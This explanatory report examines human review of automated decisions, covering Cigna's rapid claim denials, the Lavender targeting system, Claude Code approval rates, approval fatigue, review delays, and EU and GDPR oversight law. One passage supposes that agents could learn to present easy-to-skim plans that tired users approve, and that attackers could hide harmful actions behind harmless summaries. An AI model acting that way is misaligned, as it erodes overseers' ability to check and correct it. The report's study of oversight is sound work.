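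According to Cigna's internal records, its doctors denied over 300,000 claims in this way during two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials at a time, so the average probably reflects large batches rather than a quick look at each claim.

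An average this low limits how many claims can have had a proper review, however the doctors divided their time:

share of cases that got at least *t* seconds ≤ average seconds per case / *t*

If a doctor needs at least 30 seconds to check a claim, at most 1.2 / 30, or 4 percent, of the claims can have had a real check, even if the doctors spent no time on the others.

This does not prove that the denials were wrong. If the list is sound and a claim plainly fails to match it, another minute of review might change nothing. ProPublica describes one mistaken denial, though a single case can't show how often the list was wrong. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had shown that Nick van Terheyden, a physician, was deficient in vitamin D. He appealed, and seven months after the test an independent reviewer found that it had been necessary.

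Appeals can't show this either, because Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. In a letter to the company, the congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers cited a group of denials separate from PxDx, those of requests for approval before treatment. ProPublica reports that about 80 percent of those denials were overturned on appeal or review. If PxDx appeals succeeded at that rate and 5 percent of patients appealed, 4 percent of all PxDx denials would have been reversed on appeal, and 95 percent would never have been reexamined.

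Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings. Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* quotes the company as saying that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed by both sides in a lawsuit over the denials, Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another figure. They said doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

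In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of that lawsuit to continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Many of Cigna's health plans promise that a medical director will decide whether care is necessary. The court rejected an interpretation that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". But it also found that the claims of three of the six patients had never gone through PxDx, and it dismissed the patients' demand for the unpaid benefits themselves.

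The ruling does not confirm the 1.2-second figure, because at this stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. The two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, when their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed that arguments over whether the case can cover other patients run from October 2026 to March 2027. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, so better evidence of how its doctors worked may still emerge.

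### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham wrote in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants and potential bombing targets. He cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and according to the article, the main check was whether the person was a man.

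The army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would be lawful.

The 20 seconds is an officer's recollection, not a measurement, so it is weaker evidence than Cigna's spreadsheets. But the officers also described what they checked, which makes their accounts more informative in that respect. According to the article, the army had examined a sample of several hundred targets and found the system right about 90 percent of the time. Confirming that a target is a man would catch few of the remaining errors, even if the officer spent a full minute on it, because a civilian man whom the system had mistaken for a militant would still pass.

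### AI agents that ask permission

AI agents produce much more detailed records of approval than insurers or armies publish. Claude Code, the agent that the data analysts used, can run commands and edit files on a user's computer. By default it asks the user for permission before each action, so the user is also the reviewer. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives the best-known figure from Anthropic, that users approve 93 percent of these requests.

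In later usage data from Anthropic, users approved 97 percent of single commands but turned down whole plans more often. This could be because people think harder about a plan than about its separate steps, or because a plan contains more to disagree with.

Neither percentage shows that users approve without looking, since most of the requests may be harmless. The logs don't record whether each decision was correct, so nobody can tell from them which approvals were over-reliance and which were sensible agreement.

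Changes over time are more revealing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's use of Claude Code changed with experience. Users can switch on full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking at all. According to Blockchain News, new users did this in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did it in more than 40 percent. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next.)

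Judging by these numbers, many users seem to stop checking each step and watch for trouble instead. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they step in when something seems unusual. A user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing, but a user on auto-approve has to interrupt it, so the change of method alone would increase interruptions somewhat. The data don't show how many harmful actions each method stopped.

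Anthropic adds that part of the rise in auto-approve may come from people adjusting the product to preferences they already had. Anthropic's auto-approve data also cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared in February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from the others from the start, so the figures don't prove that experience changed anyone's habits.

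### What is known about approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny when a person must approve many similar requests. It would explain why people approve so much, and it has become a common argument against asking permission for every step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents also weakens the abilities that oversight requires, such as critical judgment and knowledge of the task.

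Their paper is a position paper with no measurements of its own. For approval fatigue it relies on other sources, including Anthropic's announcement of a mode that replaces many of the permission requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, have identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. The companies are well placed to know, since they can see how people use their products. However, a company introducing an alternative to permission requests also has a reason to emphasize the requests' weaknesses.

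Several of the paper's other claims rest on measurements from different kinds of work. One study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Another, by Ancker and colleagues (2017), measured fatigue from repeated alerts in a clinical software system. Clinicians who tire of alerts can ignore them, but ignoring an agent's request stops its work, so the easy response is to approve it. Research on alerts therefore makes approval fatigue plausible but doesn't show how strong it is.

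The most worrying claim, and the one with the least evidence, is that agents could learn to present plans that are easy to skim. This could happen if companies train agents on users' approvals and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly. Users would then check the plans even less. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop but report no case of it. *The Singapore Consensus* mentions a related danger that Google DeepMind has anticipated, in which an attacker causes approval fatigue or hides a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

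A company could measure approval fatigue in its own logs. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people spend less and less time on each request while their approval rate stays the same. That pattern is ambiguous, because a user who has learned to recognize safe commands will also get faster. Their better suggestion is to plant known errors, which they call canaries, and count how many of them reviewers catch early and late in a session. These are probe trials in real work, and a falling catch rate would be hard to explain as growing skill.

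### Earlier cases in the queue

Reviewing many cases in a row can also distort judgment without fatigue or AI advice. In *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, Echterhof, Yarmand and McAuley (2022) studied whether the recent decisions of 117 academic reviewers influenced their next one as they rated applicants to a graduate program at a large American university.

To find out, they trained a statistical model on 305 facts about each applicant, such as grades. The model predicted admission decisions with 98 percent accuracy. It had no information about the order in which reviewers read the files, so its predictions could serve as a baseline unaffected by earlier cases. Soon after a reviewer had accepted someone, the model usually assigned high confidence to the reviewer's next decision. That confidence fell as the reviewer rejected more applicants in a row.

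Echterhoff and colleagues conclude that reviewers anchor on their own previous decisions. An average applicant looks good after many weak ones and may get in, but may be rejected after many strong ones. This is a looser use of "anchoring" than usual, since the earlier cases push the judgment away from them rather than toward them. An invoice reviewer who has just confirmed ten obvious frauds might similarly dismiss a doubtful invoice because it looks innocent by comparison.

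The admissions records have limits. No rule fixed the order in which reviewers read the files, so the order may reflect their choices. And a decision that the model rates as unlikely is not necessarily wrong.

A separate experiment supports the idea that order matters. Online workers judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, and their agreement with the correct answers rose by 7 percent when software chose each next item to offset their recent decisions. Reordering the items takes no extra time from the reviewer. Requiring a minimum time per case would not change the order of the queue.

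### No field test of a forced delay

None of these records comes from an organization that made some reviewers wait while others proceeded as usual. Cigna's figures cover only fast reviews. The Allegheny study compares decisions before and after the county introduced a score. The county's only obstacle was supervisor approval, which made it harder to reject the recommendation. Claude Code users chose how closely to supervise the agent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend requiring users to record their own view first and letting them choose when to see the AI's output, but tested neither.

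A company with a large queue could run the missing trial by setting a minimum review time for a random half of its reviewers and planting the same errors in both groups' cases. It could then compare how often each group rejected incorrect advice and how often it rejected correct advice.

The company would need far more cases to measure the harm from the delay than to measure the benefit. If reviewers normally catch half of the planted errors and the delay raises this to 65 percent, about 170 planted errors per group would be enough to detect the improvement by the usual standards. Detecting a fall from 95 to 94 percent in agreement with correct advice would take about 8,100 ordinary cases per group, and more if only a few reviewers handled them all. Yet for a system that is 95 percent accurate, that one-point fall would cancel most or all of the gain from catching more errors.

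## What slowing reviewers costs and what the law requires

Until somebody runs that trial, a company can only estimate what a forced delay would cost. The illustrative calculation below uses invented figures, except for one that comes from an experiment.

A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each case gets through 120 cases an hour. Adding 15 seconds per case cuts this to 80, so the company must pay for 50 percent more hours to review the same number of cases. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases, and the delay raises the share of these errors that the reviewer catches by 19 percentage points, as the longest time limit did on probe trials in the first Rastogi experiment. Assume for now that she rejects no more correct advice than before.

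For every 100 cases, the delay takes 25 minutes and she catches 0.95 more errors (19 percent of five). Each additional error caught therefore costs about 26 minutes. The general formula is

time per additional error caught = extra time per case / (AI's error rate × rise in the share of errors caught)

If the AI is wrong in only 1 percent of cases, the same delay adds up to more than two hours per error, because reviewers spend almost all of the extra time on correct recommendations.

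Spending 26 minutes to catch one more error may be worthwhile. If an hour of the reviewer's time costs $60, each additional error caught costs $26, and a fraudulent invoice can be for thousands. But the 19-point rise came from errors the researchers had chosen to be noticeable. On the AI's own low-confidence mistakes in the second Rastogi experiment, 7.5 more seconds raised accuracy by only 1.1 points. At that rate, 15 seconds would add 2.2 points, and each additional error caught would take almost four hours of review, or about $230.

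### Slowing only the doubtful cases

The company could save time by following Proposition 1 and delaying only the cases in which the software has low confidence. Suppose the software flags 20 of the 100 cases as doubtful, and these contain four of the five errors. Delaying only the flagged cases takes 5 minutes and catches 0.76 more errors, or about 6.6 minutes per extra error caught, but reviewers get no extra time to catch the fifth error.

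The table shows the effect of a worse flag. The last column shows the extra time per net correct decision gained, assuming that the delay also lowers agreement with correct advice by one percentage point.

| Cases delayed | Errors among them | Extra minutes | Additional errors caught | Minutes per additional error caught | Minutes per additional correct decision if agreement with right advice falls 1 point |
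|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 5 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 | No gain |
| 20, good flag | 4 | 5 | 0.76 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| 20, mediocre flag | 2 | 5 | 0.38 | 13.2 | 25.0 |
| 20, useless flag | 1 | 5 | 0.19 | 26.3 | No gain |

A flag that doesn't help identify errors is no better than picking 20 cases at random. Each additional error caught takes as much extra review time as it would if the company delayed every case, and four of the five errors get no extra time.

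A good flag also limits the harm from rejecting correct advice. If the company delays all 100 cases, the break-even rule implies that a one-point fall in agreement with correct recommendations cancels the benefit. If it delays only the 20 flagged cases, the fall affects just 16 correct recommendations. Agreement with those could drop by 4.75 points before the delay did more harm than good.

A company can test its flag on past cases with known answers by counting how many of the AI's errors were flagged.

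### Costs and benefits outside the calculation

A minimum review time adds more to quick cases than to slow ones, so the calculation is wrong to assume that every delayed case takes exactly 15 seconds longer. A reviewer who averages 30 seconds might spend 10 seconds on each of 80 easy cases and 110 seconds on each of 20 hard ones. A 45-second minimum would add 35 seconds to every easy case and nothing to the hard ones. Her average would rise to 58 seconds, and she would review 62 cases an hour, not the 80 that the calculation predicts. All the extra time would go to cases she had thought were easy, so it would help only if the errors she misses are in those cases.

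If the company does not hire more reviewers, a backlog builds up. At 80 cases an hour, a reviewer completes 640 in an eight-hour day instead of 960. After a five-day week she is 1,600 cases behind, which is two and a half days' work. A long queue may also make her rush and rely more on the AI, as people did in the experiment by Snyder and colleagues. The 45-second minimum would not prevent her from spending only 45 seconds on a case that needs three minutes.

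Late decisions can do harm, especially in emergencies. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that looks for acute bleeding in head scans, and lists delayed diagnosis among the risks. An extra 15 seconds per scan will rarely matter to one patient, but if 40 scans are waiting, the last patient waits ten minutes longer, so a hospital would need to exempt urgent cases from the rule.

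Reviewers may also find the timer frustrating and look for ways around it. They could open five cases at once so that the timers run together, or answer email during the wait. The company would still record 45 seconds per case, even if reviewers spent no more time on each case than before.

The calculation also leaves out some benefits, such as preserving reviewers' skills. If overseeing AI agents weakens people's abilities, as Mitchell and colleagues argue, a delay might slow this loss by giving reviewers time to work through the case themselves. Requiring reviewers to give their own answer first seems more likely to help, because it makes them practice. The experiments on delay were too short to show either effect.

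Another benefit is accountability, since a reviewer who has read the paperwork can answer for the decision. This can also matter legally, because some laws treat a decision differently if the person who approved it made no real contribution.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical diagnosis. Software that checks invoices is probably not among them. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limitations, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

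These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union postponed them through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. There are now two starting dates:

- Article 14 applies from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as hiring or credit scoring.
- It applies from August 2, 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

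A system already on the market before the relevant date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterward. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such changes. Older guidance can give outdated deadlines. For example, *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for hospitals published a month before the amendment, tells them to prepare for August 2026.

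Article 14 sets no minimum review time. Its only numerical requirement is that at least two competent people separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a person's face on camera, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. Dennstädt and colleagues quote Article 26 as requiring hospitals, employers and other organizations that use high-risk systems to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could reasonably include enough time, but the article doesn't give a figure.

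Technical standards could eventually be more specific. A company that follows the EU's official AI standards is presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, only one of these standards had been published, on quality management. The others were still in development, and their lateness was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. No official EU standard therefore sets a minimum review time yet.

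### Why awareness may not be enough

The duty concerns awareness of automation bias, but being aware of a bias doesn't mean resisting it. Norris found no consistent sign that forewarning people about anchoring made them adjust further from the anchor. In the chatbot experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, explaining manipulative tactics beforehand made no significant difference either. These experiments tested anchoring and manipulation, not automation bias, but they suggest that a paragraph in a user manual warning about the bias would change little.

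*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that the duty is difficult to enforce. It also argues that the Act puts too much of the burden on providers, and so does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. For example, the provider of a hiring system can explain automation bias on the screen, but the employer decides how many applications a recruiter must review per hour.

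### When a review counts as human involvement

European data protection law gives companies a stronger reason to care about hurried approvals. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 limits when an organization may let software alone make a decision with legal or similarly serious consequences for someone, such as turning down an online credit application. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them, or the person explicitly consents.

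A company can avoid these restrictions by having a person make the decision, but only if that person is meaningfully involved. Rijo reports that guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities have required this since 2017, and that a reviewer who approves every score does not meet the requirement. The US court in the Cigna case took a similar view of health plans that promise a medical director's decision.

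The EU's highest court extended Article 22 further in a 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it. A bank whose staff nearly always follow the score can't assume that their sign-off keeps the score from counting as an automated decision. But a high agreement rate could also mean that the staff examined each case and found the score sound.

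In October 2026, the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reported that the Dutch regulator had fined Uber almost €825 million, partly for giving drivers too little information. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's system automatically deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings, which cost them income. Uber has since stopped the practice and has appealed. No reviewers were involved, so the case doesn't establish how quickly a person can approve a decision and still have the approval count.

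Guidance from regulators describes what a reviewer needs in more detail:

- The Dutch regulator warned that time constraints can affect decisions, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. Its final guidance, which Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* summarizes, asks reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including ones that the algorithm did not use.
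- The Spanish regulator, in AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, asks whether the reviewer can step in before the decision takes effect, and wants assurances that she does the job diligently.
- The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors the EU's own institutions, published a checklist in which EDPS (2026) calls for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high. The law firm DLA Piper notes that a policy may promise a human in the loop while the actual workflow gives that person little time, information or authority.

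None of this guidance appears to set a minimum review time, but some of the requirements imply one, because a reviewer who spends about a second on each case can't consider factors that the algorithm left out.

Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. Since February 5, 2026, organizations there may make most significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, such as a way to contest the outcome. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The amount of human involvement still determines which rules apply, because the British regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) cites evidence that organizations implement such involvement inconsistently. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November report,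 still described the guidance as forthcoming.

A legal minimum review time would be easy to check, but it would have to be the same for simple and difficult cases, and a reviewer could satisfy it by waiting. Regulators can use review times as evidence without a legal minimum. A very low average, like the one in Cigna's records, rules out a proper check of most cases, but an average of 45 seconds proves much less because the records don't show what the reviewer did in that time.

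### Whether oversight rules legitimize flawed systems

Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) summarizes his critique, which draws on 41 policy documents from around the world. Such rules let an organization use a risky algorithm as long as a person can correct it. But there is little evidence that people do this reliably. They accept some wrong outputs and override some right ones. The rules may therefore make a flawed system look acceptable without making it safer.

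Green would require institutions to justify using an algorithm, and to show that people can oversee it, before they adopt it. The public would have a say in the approval. Sterz and colleagues also note the irony that organizations often introduce an AI because it is supposed to outperform human experts, then appoint those same experts to catch its mistakes.

A forced delay could make this problem worse. If a company shows that its reviewers spent 45 seconds on each decision, a regulator may believe the oversight works, even if the reviewers caught no more errors than before. But some oversight does work. The hotline workers in Allegheny County declined many of the investigations that a faulty score had labeled mandatory.

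In reply, Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed and ask what would make oversight effective. They treat reducing risk as its main purpose and propose four conditions:

- Causal power means that the reviewer can change the outcome. A stop button that doesn't work fails this condition, and so does an override that everyone ignores.
- Epistemic access means that she knows enough about the case and the system to recognize a risk and what to do about it.
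- Self-control means that she can decide on an action and carry it out, which requires her to stay attentive.
- Fitting intentions means that she wants to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues say that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. On this view, a company can't make a reviewer responsible just by naming her as the person in charge.

Judged by these conditions, a delay does little by itself. More time may improve epistemic access if the reviewer can find the problem in the paperwork. But the physicians in the heart-sound trial needed to know that the AI had begun to fail, and more time did not reveal this. A delay also gives no authority to a reviewer whose overrides have no effect. It may even weaken self-control, because waiting for a timer is dull and Sterz and colleagues warn that attention wanders during dull work.

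The four conditions only partly answer Green, because they describe what effective oversight would require without showing that a company with thousands of cases a day can meet them. Gaube and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, come closer to meeting Green's demand for evidence by judging oversight on whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They also warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so.

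### Alternatives to a delay

A company could start by measuring how many errors its reviewers catch. If it plants an error in one case in a hundred, a reviewer who handles 960 cases a day sees about 48 planted errors a week, and checking those cases takes her less than five minutes a day. If she catches half, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points in either direction, so one week's results can distinguish her from a colleague who catches 80 percent but not from one who catches 60 percent.

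Planted errors show which reviewers need help and whether a delay has helped them, but they don't catch any of the AI's own mistakes. The company must make sure that a planted error never takes effect if a reviewer approves it. Otherwise, it could block a genuine supplier's payment, for example. The company also needs ordinary cases with known answers to detect under-reliance, as it does with probe trials.

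Another option is to ask reviewers for fewer approvals, which may also reduce approval fatigue. Reviewing 100 cases at 30 seconds each takes 50 minutes. If the software decides 80 of them alone, the reviewer can spend two and a half minutes on each of the other 20 in the same time.

Whether this helps depends on how many of the errors the flag catches. Suppose she currently catches half of the five errors, or 2.5 on average. With the good flag, four errors are among the 20 cases, and she must catch 62.5 percent of them to do as well as before. That seems achievable if she has five times as long for each case. With the mediocre flag, only two errors are among the 20, so she would catch fewer than before even if she found both.

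Sterz and colleagues describe a more careful way to decide which cases need a person. In conformal prediction, the AI produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a probability the organization chooses, such as 95 percent. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it. If it has several, a person chooses among them, which has improved accuracy on some tasks. In a yes-or-no task, a set with both answers gives the reviewer no recommendation to anchor on.

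The law limits this option. The 80 cases that nobody reviews are solely automated decisions, so if they significantly affect a person, in the EU the company would need one of the exceptions in Article 22. This would be an obstacle for many loans and job applications, though it may not be for invoices between companies.

An organization can also monitor the AI across many decisions, as Schlicker and colleagues proposed for hospitals. Some problems are visible only when many decisions are examined together, such as a system that treats one group of patients worse than another. Gaube and colleagues call this monitoring systemic oversight and distinguish it from real-time oversight, in which a person corrects individual outputs. They add a third layer for checking compliance with laws and contracts.

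Suppose an AI normally classifies 20 percent of heart recordings as abnormal and a fault raises this to 30 percent. A physician who hears ten recordings a day would see three abnormal results instead of two, which could easily be chance. A hospital that processes 500 a day would see about 150 instead of 100. The usual day-to-day variation is about nine, so the hospital could detect the change within a day. But the rise could also come from a change in the patients, and the totals don't show which results were wrong. Monitoring the totals would also miss a fault that produced as many false alarms as missed murmurs.

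The table compares these options using the figures from the illustration.

| Option | Extra reviewer time per 100 cases | What it can do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay every case | 25 minutes | Catch errors that the reviewer could see with more time | Errors that need knowledge she lacks |
| Delay the 20 flagged cases | 5 minutes | Catch the same kind of error in doubtful cases | The AI's confident mistakes |
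| Plant one error per 100 cases | 30 seconds | Measure how well reviewers catch errors | The AI's own mistakes |
| Review only the flagged cases, for longer | None | Allow a thorough review of doubtful cases | Every error in the other 80 |
| Monitor totals | None, but analysts need time | Detect faults and unfair patterns | Isolated mistakes |

Several of these options work better together. To calculate what a delay costs per error, a company needs to know how much the delay raises detection, and planting errors is the most direct way to measure that. If monitoring shows that the AI has become less accurate, a delay is more worthwhile because each extra minute of review finds more errors.
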